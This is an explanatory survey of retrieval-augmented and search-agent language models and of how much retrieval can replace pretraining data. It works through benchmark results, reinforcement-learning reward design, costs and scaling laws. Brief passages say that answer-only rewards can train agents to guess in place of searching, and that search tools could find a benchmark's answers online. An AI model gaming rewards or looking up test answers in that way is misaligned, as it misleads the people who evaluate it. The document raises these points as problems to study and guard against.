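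Using a tool takes some knowledge too, because a request with a misspelt or missing field fails. In *Factored Agents*, Roth, Hidey and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o plan what to do and a small model, which had memorised the formats of 30 tools, write the requests. On simulated retail tasks, the success rate rose from 37% to as much as 45%. On airline tasks, three of the five small models they tried made the results worse, so the evidence for splitting the work this way is mixed.

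Memory kept between sessions lets an agent reuse what it learned in earlier work. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from scientific computing. An agent had to install a program that traces how software reads and writes files. It learned by trial and error that the installation failed with the default compiler and needed an extra setting on that system. The run took 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens, but the agent saved none of what it learned. On the next run, an agent would have had to discover the same details again, and a larger training collection would be unlikely to contain them.

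A coordinator splits a task into parts and gives each to another agent. It adds no source of knowledge, but each agent has its own context, so together they can read far more than one model could. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Splitting the work is useful for finding the founders of fifty ironworks, because the searches are independent. It would not speed up the search for Penhale's birthplace, because each query depends on the previous result.

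### Training a model to search

Prompting a model to search does not make it good at searching, and demonstrations like those for WebGPT are expensive to collect. Most of the recent work instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

In Search-R1, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. There is no reward for a well-written query. Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms, of which GRPO is the easier to follow. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt i gets an advantage

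Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of four attempts succeed, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful attempts get +1 and the others −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Leaving out some terms that keep training stable, the model then maximises, for each attempt,

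J = Σ Iₜ × A × ρₜ / Σ Iₜ

where the sums run over all tokens t in the attempt, including the retrieved passages. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Iₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the retriever.

Setting Iₜ to 0 leaves the retrieved passages out of the loss, because the model chose only its query, not the words of the local history that the search returned. Without this mask, a successful attempt would train the model to reproduce the retrieved passages and a failed one would train it not to. Neither would make it better at searching. *R-Search* (2025) describes the effect as noise in the training signal. In Search-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% over seven question sets when trained with the mask and 34.3% without it.

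The mask also lets a model practise on a document collection without training directly on its text. Some of the content may still get into the weights, because the model's reasoning often repeats what it has read. R-Search uses this deliberately by masking the retrieved documents but training on the evidence that the model writes down from them.

The scores below are averages of the Search-R1 results for the 7-billion-parameter model, calculated separately for three sets of mostly one-step questions and four sets of multi-step questions.

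| Method | One-step questions (%) | Multi-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the weights | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6 | 22.4 |
| One search before answering | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 36.1 |

A single search nearly doubled the score on one-step questions but added much less on multi-step ones, where Search-R1 did far better. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of repeated searching, because of the two systems, only Search-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. Training without search also raised both scores. Part of that gain may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, which matters when only exact matches count.

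Later work has mostly tried to improve the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes ReSearch, a system that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. A harder problem is that a single reward at the end gives little information about which query helped, as *LOTAPO* (2026) points out. In the Penhale example, the failed query about the wrong Dunmere would get the same credit as the three that worked.

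Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce guessing. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) sorts attempts by whether the correct answer appeared in the search results and whether the model gave it. A correct answer earns full reward even if it never appeared in the results, so training can favour recall from the weights over searching. If the answer did appear but the model failed to give it, the attempt earns nothing, even though the search was good. One remedy is to reward the search directly, as *QREF* (2026) does by training a model to rewrite an agent's queries and scoring each rewrite by how much more of the needed evidence it retrieves.

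Learning to search requires a different kind of training data: tasks, answers that software can check, and somewhere to practise. Search-R1 used the training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. Researchers can also make tasks from ordinary text. *MaskSearch* (2025) hides parts of a passage and has the model search for what is missing, much as REALM did when training its retriever. *HindSearch* (2026) lists projects that train models on the live web and others that simulate a search engine to save money. Learning to search therefore replaces some memorising of facts, but it requires new questions and environments, many of which developers make from the same web pages and encyclopedias.

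### Separating the agent from the retriever

The standard test of persistent searching is BrowseComp, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. Agents normally search the live web, so a good score could come from a capable agent or a good search engine, and repeating the test a month later could give a different result.

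In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty by using a fixed set of documents. They had OpenAI's o3 find web pages that supported each answer, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them. This left 830 questions with about six evidence documents each. The researchers then split every question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for those, as plausible distractions. The final collection has 100,195 documents, and any agent can search it with any retriever.

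| Model | Accuracy with keyword search (%) | Accuracy with embedding search (%) | Accuracy when given all the evidence (%) | Searches per question, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | not tested | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9 | 10.4 | not tested | 1.7 |

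These models are now old, but the comparisons between columns are still informative. GPT-4.1 could answer nearly every question when it had the right documents, so its main difficulty was finding them. A better retriever helped every model, and most of them searched slightly less because they needed fewer follow-up queries.

The benchmark also allows a direct comparison between an agent and a single lookup. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as one query, the best embedding model found 47.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results and 76.7% in its top 1,000. GPT-5 used the same retriever about 22 times, with five results each time. It saw at most about 109 documents, which included 79.0% of the evidence documents. Writing new queries based on earlier results therefore found more of the evidence than taking about nine times as many documents from one search. The difference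 was even larger with keyword search, where a single search found 4.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results and GPT-5 found 61.7%.

The weaker models mostly stopped searching too soon. Qwen3-32B was only ten points behind GPT-4.1 when both were given the evidence, but it searched less than once per question on average. Search-R1 did no better, despite its training. Its practice questions usually needed only a couple of searches, which may not teach a model to continue for twenty. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from lowest to highest increased the number of searches from 1.9 to 23.9 and accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%.

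Small models still score low on the benchmark. In *CAFE* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters got 4.4% of answers exactly right before search training and 7.7% after. The fixed collection may also make searching look too easy. When Chen's group added millions of ordinary web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with embedding search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. *CORE* (2026) also uses a harder variant that keeps only questions whose every step has support in a separate collection of 553 million web documents.

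### The same model with and without tools

The strongest models now score above 90% on the original BrowseComp, which leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as of September 2026. Earlier models scored far lower, and a search tool alone made little difference. When BrowseComp launched in 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. Most of the progress since then must have come from models that search better.

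Humanity's Last Exam gives a better idea of what tools add to a model that already knows a lot. It has 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects, and developers often report scores with and without tools. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores below in June from the developers' own reports. The last column is the gain as a share of the questions the model missed without tools.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Share of misses recovered |
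|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |

Tools added fewer points for the stronger models, mostly because those models had fewer misses to begin with. Tools corrected between an eighth and a fifth of each model's misses. The best model without tools beat the weakest two with them, so on these questions looking things up did not make up for a weaker model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools by November, up from 65.6% for its predecessor, also with tools.

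Some of the gain probably comes from calculations in code rather than from retrieval. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the benchmark, Mythos Preview could use web search, page fetching and code execution, with up to 3 million tokens per question. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Without these precautions, a search tool could raise the score by finding the exam's answers online.

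A team of agents with a coordinator scores a little higher than a single agent. On BrowseComp, Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% as a single agent to 93.3% as a team, which cut its errors by nearly half. Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%.

### Does memory help?

Memory can matter a great deal within a single long task. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules as it plays. Buntz (2026) reported in R&D World that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. For long programming tasks, OpenAI also lets the model keep notes and search its earlier contexts, because repeated summaries can lose details such as why a fix failed.

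Results for memory that carries over from one attempt or task to another are less consistent. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tested a popular design that records which tool followed which in earlier successes and uses this to suggest the next tool. The study ran nine open models on two benchmarks, three times each. The better of two such systems significantly improved the results in only four of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and on one benchmark it made 2.7 times as many model calls.

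Even those gains had little to do with what the memory contained. Hwang and colleagues tested three models with the memory's suggestions removed or replaced with random tools. Where the memory had helped, most of the benefit remained. A single instruction not to give up before trying the available tools worked about as well. The memory seems to have helped mainly by making the agent try more things.

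Written advice worked better. When a model turned the same experience into short notes on what to do and avoid, results improved significantly in nine of the 18 combinations and got significantly worse in one, with almost no extra model calls. In one example, a note led the agent to look up a holiday's date before using it, a step that the graph of tools never suggested.

In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) studied memory passed between repeated attempts at one task. Storing individual facts, such as where a file is, did not make agents more accurate, but it shortened their runs by 19% to 26% on tasks where the same facts were useful again. When the agent explored a branching tree of possible actions, storing a summary of what went wrong raised accuracy on a set of 51 database questions from 49.0% to 60.8%, or six more correct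 answers. When the agent made five attempts in sequence, the improvement was not statistically significant.

The most positive result comes from Phronix, which saves working procedures as code and checks them before reuse. Using procedures saved from earlier runs, it solved 87% to 91% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 27% to 65% for the same models without them, and used less than a third of the tokens. The benefit is largest for recurring tasks, where the agent can reuse a solution it has already found. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can avoid repeating work, but weaker evidence that memory helps them with new problems.

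### Tokens, time and money

Agents cost more than single lookups mainly because they read the same text many times. In BrowseComp-Plus, each search returned five extracts of up to 512 tokens, or 2,560 tokens in total. After the second search the model reads 5,120 tokens, after the third 7,680, and so on. Over 22 searches this comes to

2,560 × (1 + 2 + … + 22) ≈ 648,000 tokens

although only about 56,000 of them are different. At the $8 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, a single lookup would cost 2 cents and the 22 searches $5.18, leaving out whatever the model writes.

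Developers reduce this cost by storing the results of processing text so the model can reuse them. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reuse, which brings the cost of the 22 searches down to about 57 cents, before any charge for storage. These prices have been falling quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut the charge for reuse by 75% when it released the previous version.

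Measured costs are often higher, because agents also reason at length and open full pages. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that running the earlier Fable 5 on 100 web tasks cost $580.87, or nearly $6 per task, with a success rate of 80%. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task at the model's highest setting, on tests that cover much more than search. The model used about 100 input tokens for every output token.

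Anthropic reported results for a team of agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent using Claude Opus 4 planned the research and gave parts of it to agents using the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. The team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and teams about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, however the work is divided. Working in parallel cut the time for complex requests by up to 90%, but Anthropic considered teams worthwhile only for valuable tasks whose parts are largely independent.

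## How much pretraining can retrieval replace?

Searching makes every answer more expensive, so developers might hope to save on training by using a smaller model, less computation or less text. Researchers have measured savings in model size and computation since 2021, but neither necessarily means that the model needs less text.

### Early results on size and computation

In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text from a varied collection called the Pile about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which have about 25 times as many parameters. Retrieval helped about equally at every model size from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and on some datasets it helped as much as making the model ten times larger.

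RETRO needed fewer parameters, but not less training text. Borgeaud's group trained all its models, with and without retrieval, on about 419 billion tokens. During testing, RETRO could also search a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens, more than four times as much. Copying explains only part of its advantage. On one set of Wikipedia articles, a version of RETRO had a perplexity of 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched the whole datastore, partly because the datastore contained some of the test text. But retrieval also helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match.

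Izacard and colleagues made a similar comparison with Atlas in 2022. With 11 billion parameters and 64 training examples, Atlas answered 42.4% of the trivia questions in Natural Questions correctly, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, answered 39.6%. Retrieval may not account for the whole lead, because Atlas was fine-tuned on the examples and PaLM only had them in its prompt. Retrieval made up for size much less well on the exam questions in MMLU. Atlas scored 47.9%, slightly more than GPT-3, and used about a ninth of the training computation, but DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 67.5%.

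Atlas needed a lot of training text too. It started from T5, an existing language model, then trained on the same web and Wikipedia passages that its datastore contained. But the datastore made its answers easier to update. Izacard's group tested it on facts that changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer played for. After training on the 2017 answers, Atlas got 57.7% of them right with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. When the researchers swapped in a 2020 copy, without retraining, it got 53.1% of the 2020 answers right, compared with 2.9% for T5 without retrieval.

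Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, made the case for saving computation. They built MassiveDS, an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested it with several models. These are the results for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Without retrieval (%) | With MassiveDS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 77.0 |
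| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 49.3 |

On the two trivia tests, this model needed a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens to beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which ran without retrieval. On the exams, retrieval did not let a smaller model beat a larger one.

Adding text to a datastore takes much less computation than training on it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and embedding takes two. The embedding model that Shao's group used has 177 million parameters, so embedding a token took about 0.35 billion operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same token takes 42 billion, about 119 times as many. But 83% of MassiveDS is general web text, so the system as a whole used more scraped text than the model alone.

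One result did suggest that simple look-ups need less training. Pythia, a family of open models, trained on at most 300 billion tokens, while the OLMo models in the study trained on up to 2 or 3 trillion tokens of better text. With retrieval and equal training compute, the two families did about equally well on trivia. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia's scores stayed close to chance even with 12 billion parameters, while OLMo's improved with retrieval. Models seem to learn early in training to copy an answer from a passage, but reasoning with a passage takes more training, better text or both.

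The small gains on exams were also partly due to the datastore. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, filtered their Common Crawl text from 894 billion words down to 172 billion, then added books, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics and forums to reach 380 billion. With this datastore, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on competition mathematics. The variety of sources mattered, because with the same simple search, Wikipedia alone raised the average score from 48.3% to only 49.4%, while the full collection raised it to 52.2%. A useful datastore can therefore be much smaller than the web, although building one still requires crawling the web to find the pages worth keeping.

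### Searching the training data again

None of these studies isolates what retrieval adds when the amount of text stays the same. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* by letting models search the data they had trained on. They trained five models on 13 public datasets, mostly filtered web pages, with about 1.2 trillion tokens in total. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and was then given a retriever and a reranker for the same datasets.

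The main result is a compute multiplier: how many times more training computation a model would need to match, without retrieval, its own score with retrieval. To calculate it, Fang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the MMLU scores of the five models without retrieval:

score = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²))))

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The curve starts at 0.25, the score from guessing, and levels off at 0.9407, which the researchers took as the highest achievable score. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6% with retrieval. According to the curve, a model without retrieval needs 2.98 × 10²² operations to reach that score, which is 5.28 times as many.

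| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | MMLU alone (%) | MMLU with retrieval (%) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 147 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.28 |
| 12.6 | 252 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.17 |
| 23.3 | 503 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.74 |
| 36.8 | 786 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.23 |
| 77.8 | 1,573 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.88 |

The multiplier averages 4.86 but is only 2.88 for the largest model. How fast it falls is uncertain, partly because the 2.88 figure relies on extending the curve to nearly three times the computation of any model in the study. The calculation also divides by the computation each model actually used, although some models scored above or below the curve. Reading both scores off the curve instead gives multipliers of about 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, which would mean the benefit levels off.

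The table also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the curve. The 36.8-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% with retrieval, while the 77.8-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% without it. The smaller model was trained on half as much text, using about a quarter of the computation.

A system that searches its training data might find the test questions there. Fang's group found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500, a set of competition problems, in the public datasets. They then removed every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 with a Math-500 problem. The MMLU results hardly changed, and the gain on Math-500 shrank but was still substantial. The filter rules out simple copying, but it cannot catch reworded questions.

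The average multiplier from retrieval was 6.2 for science and mathematics but only 2.5 for the humanities, which seem to depend more on memory. It was highest, at 9.3, for a mixed category that includes medicine. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in pretraining, and that extra text in the context may help the model work through a problem as well as supplying facts.

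### From computation to text

A compute multiplier is not a measure of text. Converting one into the other is an inference from these results, not something the study reports. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, as they did in these five models, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The number of tokens therefore grows with the square root of computation:

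√4.86 ≈ 2.2 and √2.88 ≈ 1.7

On average, a model with retrieval did as well on MMLU as one trained on about 2.2 times as much text. For the largest model the factor was 1.7, so training on 1.57 trillion tokens and adding retrieval matched training on about 2.7 trillion without it. The conversion assumes that a developer would also make the model larger. If the size stayed fixed, matching the retrieval score would probably take even more text, because adding only text is a less efficient use of computation.

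These figures don't show that the whole system used less text, because even the smallest model could search all 1.2 trillion tokens. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, Fang's group had the smallest model search only the 147 billion tokens it had trained on. Its MMLU score rose from 48.7% to 58.6%, compared with 60.6% when it searched everything. On the fitted curve, 58.6% corresponds to a multiplier of about 3.8, or 1.9 times the tokens. A system with 147 billion tokens of text therefore matched the expected score of a model trained on about 285 billion.

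This is the most direct evidence here that retrieval can reduce the amount of text a developer needs, but it comes from one exam and one fairly small model. It does not show that half the text would be enough to learn a language with few written sources. Current models also train on far more text. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, 21 times as many as the largest model in this study.

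### Facts improve more than skills

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used the finished Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They added one technique at a time:

| Method | SimpleQA (%) | MMLU (%) | Math-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.5 | 71.6 | 48.7 |
| With retrieval | 65.7 | 76.6 | 56.7 |
| Adding a reranker | 74.0 | 77.7 | 56.8 |
| Adding a majority vote over several answers | not applicable | 81.0 | 64.3 |
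| Also varying the passages | not applicable | 82.1 | 64.4 |

The SimpleQA result comes entirely from retrieval and reranking. A small model that could recall almost none of these obscure facts scored 74.0%, close to the 75.6% that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored from memory on the cleaned version of the test. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but a datastore can evidently replace a lot of memorising for such facts.

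On MMLU, retrieval and reranking contributed 6.1 points of the 10.5-point gain. The rest came from having the model answer several times and varying what it read, which takes more computation per question. The compute multiplier was 3.56 for retrieval with reranking alone and 11.1 for all the techniques together. These estimates are less certain than those for the five purpose-built models, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 on far more tokens per parameter and has not described the training data in detail.

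The SimpleQA score depended heavily on having the right page in a readable form. With a standard copy of Wikipedia from June 2025, the model scored 59.1%. When the researchers extracted the pages themselves and kept more of the tables and information boxes, it scored 69.0%. Adding the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA cites raised the score to 85.2%. Few of those pages were in Common Crawl, so a larger general crawl would be a poor substitute for them.

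A text collection that is better for training is not always better for retrieval. In an earlier comparison that Fang's group cites, a model trained on the web collection DCLM scored 53.4% on MMLU, and one trained on another collection, FineWeb-Edu, scored 42.9%. When Llama 3.1 retrieved from these collections, its scores were almost equal, at 76.4% with DCLM and 76.6% with FineWeb-Edu. Pretraining has to teach language and skills as well as facts, which may be why the choice of collection matters more for pretraining than for retrieval.

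### A scaling law with a datastore

Singh and colleagues studied the trade-off between training and retrieval by varying the size of the model, the amount of training text and the size of the datastore. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM. The datastores contained up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. In the main experiments, the models had not trained on the text in the datastore.

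They measured perplexity on the correct answer only, calculated per character. Their law for this perplexity is

L(N, D, R) = A × N^−α + B × D^−β + L₀ − C × N^−δ × (D / 10N)^−ζ × ln(1 + ηR)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. The first three terms are a standard scaling law for a model without retrieval:

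- **A × N^−α** is the part of the perplexity due to the limited size of the model. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **B × D^−β** is the part due to limited training text.
- **L₀** is what would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text.

The last term is the gain from retrieval, which lowers the perplexity:

- **C** sets the overall size of the gain on a given test.
- **N^−δ** makes the gain depend on model size. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more.
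- **(D / 10N)^−ζ** makes it depend on training, relative to ten tokens per parameter. If ζ is positive, the gain shrinks as a model of a given size trains on more text.
- **ln(1 + ηR)** makes it grow with the datastore. Because this is a logarithm, each tenfold increase in the datastore adds about the same amount once ηR is large.

For Natural Questions, C is 0.01321, δ is 0.604, ζ is 0.258 and η is one million. Take a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The size factor is 1, and the training factor is 2^−0.258, or about 0.836. The gains are then

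- for a datastore of 1 billion tokens, 0.01321 × 0.836 × ln(1,000,001) ≈ 0.153
- for a datastore of 10 billion tokens, 0.01321 × 0.836 × ln(10,000,001) ≈ 0.178

The first billion tokens in the datastore lower perplexity by 0.153, and the next nine billion lower it by another 0.025. A model with 3 billion parameters and the same 20 training tokens per parameter would gain about half as much from either the 1-billion-token or the 10-billion-token datastore.

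The actual measurements show the same early gains. In the median experiment, one datastore token per parameter already gave 91% of the largest gain. A logarithmic curve fits both this result and Shao and colleagues' finding that larger datastores kept helping with no obvious limit, because it rises steeply at first and then keeps rising more slowly. The measures also differ. A passage on the right topic can make the correct answer more probable without stating it, while a trivia question usually requires the one page that gives the answer.

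The formula cannot show how small a useful datastore could be. On every test, the constant η reached the maximum value the researchers allowed, so their data do not determine where the gain begins. The formula gives a datastore of one million tokens half the benefit of one with a billion, but this follows from the formula's shape and was not measured. Within the range they tested, the formula's average error was about 6% on results it had not been fitted to. When the researchers left one model size out of the fitting, the error rose to about 11%, mostly because the formula predicted the smallest model badly.

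### When a datastore token replaces a training token

The scaling law also gives a direct exchange rate between the two uses of text. Singh and colleagues took the perplexity that a model reached with retrieval and calculated how many training tokens, D_eff, a model of the same size would need to reach it alone. The number of training tokens that each datastore token replaces is then

σ = (D_eff − D) / R

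On average, one datastore token starts to replace more than one training token at about five training tokens per parameter, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 6.4. For a model with 1 billion parameters, roughly the first 5 billion tokens are therefore more useful as training text, and any further tokens are more useful in the datastore. On Natural Questions, each datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens at one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred.

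The exchange rate rises while the gain from retrieval shrinks because the benefit of more training shrinks even faster, so even a small improvement from retrieval corresponds to a lot of training text. How much text depends on the exponent β. In the fits without retrieval, cutting the data term by 10% takes about 35% more text on Natural Questions but 3.4 times as much on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. That is why the exchange rate on CommonsenseQA is over 1,200 at ten tokens per parameter. On another test, OpenBookQA, it turns negative at a hundred tokens per parameter. Such extreme values mostly reflect how little the models were still learning from more text, and developers could not use them to plan a smaller training collection.

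The rate at which retrieval replaces pretraining doesn't stay high as the datastore grows. If most of the gain comes from the first datastore token per parameter, a datastore twenty times larger cannot replace twenty times as much training text.

### Why repeated text still helps

Singh and colleagues also tried datastores made of text the models had already trained on. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, these datastores produced 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. Fang's group got a similar result. Searching the exact training text added 9.9 points on MMLU, or 83% of the 11.9 points gained by searching the full collection.

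Kandpal's group found that models often cannot recall facts that appeared only a few times in training, so retrieval can help even when it returns text the model was trained on. With the right page in its context, a model only has to find the answer in the text.

The remaining 8% to 28% of the gain came from new information. This part was largest for models with little training and generally fell towards zero as the number of training tokens per parameter rose. One likely reason is that all the text came from the same web collection, so the more of it a model was trained on, the fewer facts the remaining pages could add.

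These results weaken a common argument for substitution, which is that if a model does better with a datastore, the datastore has replaced text missing from its training. Most of the improvement may come from text the model was trained on but cannot recall. In that case, retrieval helps the model use more of its training text, and the developer still needs all of that text.

The same experiments also support a more limited substitution. New text in the datastore worked at least as well as repeated text, so a model can use a page it was not trained on. A developer could supply some factual pages only through retrieval, provided the model has enough other text to learn from. For small models on these tests, a rough estimate of "enough" is the crossover at about five tokens per parameter. Neither group tried the different approach of training a model deliberately not to memorise facts.

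### Do larger models gain less?

The two studies seem to disagree about model size. Fang and colleagues found that the gain on MMLU fell steadily from 11.9 points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. Singh and colleagues also found that perplexity improved more for smaller models on most tests, but accuracy on six multiple-choice tests improved more for larger models and those with more training.

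Part of the explanation is that perplexity on the correct answer does not measure how probable the wrong answers are. Suppose a question asks whether a bridge opened in 1874 or 1880, and 1874 is right. A small model reads a passage about Victorian bridges, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 for 1874 and from 0.02 to 0.10 for 1880. The right answer is now five times as probable, but the model still chooses 1880. A larger model's probability might rise from 0.10 to 0.20 for 1874 and fall from 0.12 to 0.10 for 1880. Its probability for the right answer only doubles, but it now chooses correctly.

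Singh's group checked this with a third measure, which compares the probability of the right answer with those of the other options but does not depend on which option is most probable. On five of the six tests, this measure and accuracy gave the same result for which models gained more. The reversal therefore appears once a measure takes the wrong answers into account, even if the model does not have to pick an answer.

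Scale is the other part of the explanation. Fang and colleagues' smallest training run used about four times as much computation as Singh and colleagues' largest. Very small models are often close to guessing and cannot make good use of a passage, as Pythia's results on MMLU also suggest. As they improve, they gain more from retrieval. Once a model can read well, its gain in points may shrink even if it uses retrieval equally well, because it has fewer errors left to correct. The MMLU scores fit this explanation closely, since retrieval reduced the number of errors by about 23% for all five models, from the smallest to the largest.

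This account combines two studies with different training data, retrievers and tests. A single experiment with models from 30 million to 80 billion parameters would test it better.

### Small models and a fixed retriever

The exchange rates between training and datastore tokens come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek's larger model has over 500 times as many, and it trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, well above the crossover. Applying the law to a model of that size would extrapolate far beyond the data.

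Singh and colleagues also used the same simple retriever, without a reranker, for every datastore. This makes the datastores comparable but probably understates what retrieval can do, because the retrieved passages were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. To roughly imitate a much better retriever, they added the correct answer to the search query. Results improved on factual questions but hardly changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For these problems, the retriever mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and the questions already contained nearly everything needed to solve them.

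Their retriever also required a lot of computation for models this small. Its embedding model has 8 billion parameters, compared with 177 million in the one Shao's group used. Embedding the largest datastore took about 12 times as much computation as training the 30-million-parameter model, and about a quarter as much as training the 3-billion-parameter one. The law is based only on token counts, so for the smallest models, a datastore that replaces training text can still take more computation than the training.

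## Can a model be trained to leave facts out of its weights?

Adding a datastore to a finished model does not free the part of its weights that already stores names and dates from its training data, including many it could now look up. Several research groups have instead changed pretraining so that a model learns to look facts up and gains little from memorising them. The result is called externalised knowledge, and the case for it starts from the limited capacity of the weights.

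### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a limit by counting. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and a country. A model with P weights of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings. If there are N names, and attribute a has Vₐ possible values, there are (Π Vₐ)^N possible collections of facts. To be able to learn any of these collections, the model needs at least one setting for each:

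2^(bP) ≥ (Π Vₐ)^N, or P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ

The number of weights must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, Houliston and colleagues used invented people with a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). One person then takes

log₂ 7 + log₂ 16,800 + log₂ 213 + log₂ 100 ≈ 31.2 bits

or about 7.8 bits per fact. Earlier experiments that the paper cites suggest that language models store about 2 bits per weight, so a fact of this kind should take about four weights. The tiny models in the study, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, needed about eight for each additional fact to reach 95% recall.

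Real facts take less room because one often helps to predict another. For instance, knowing a person's country makes some ages more likely than others. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) reports that smaller models were enough when the researchers made the invented facts depend on each other. The required model size still grows in proportion to the number of effectively independent facts.

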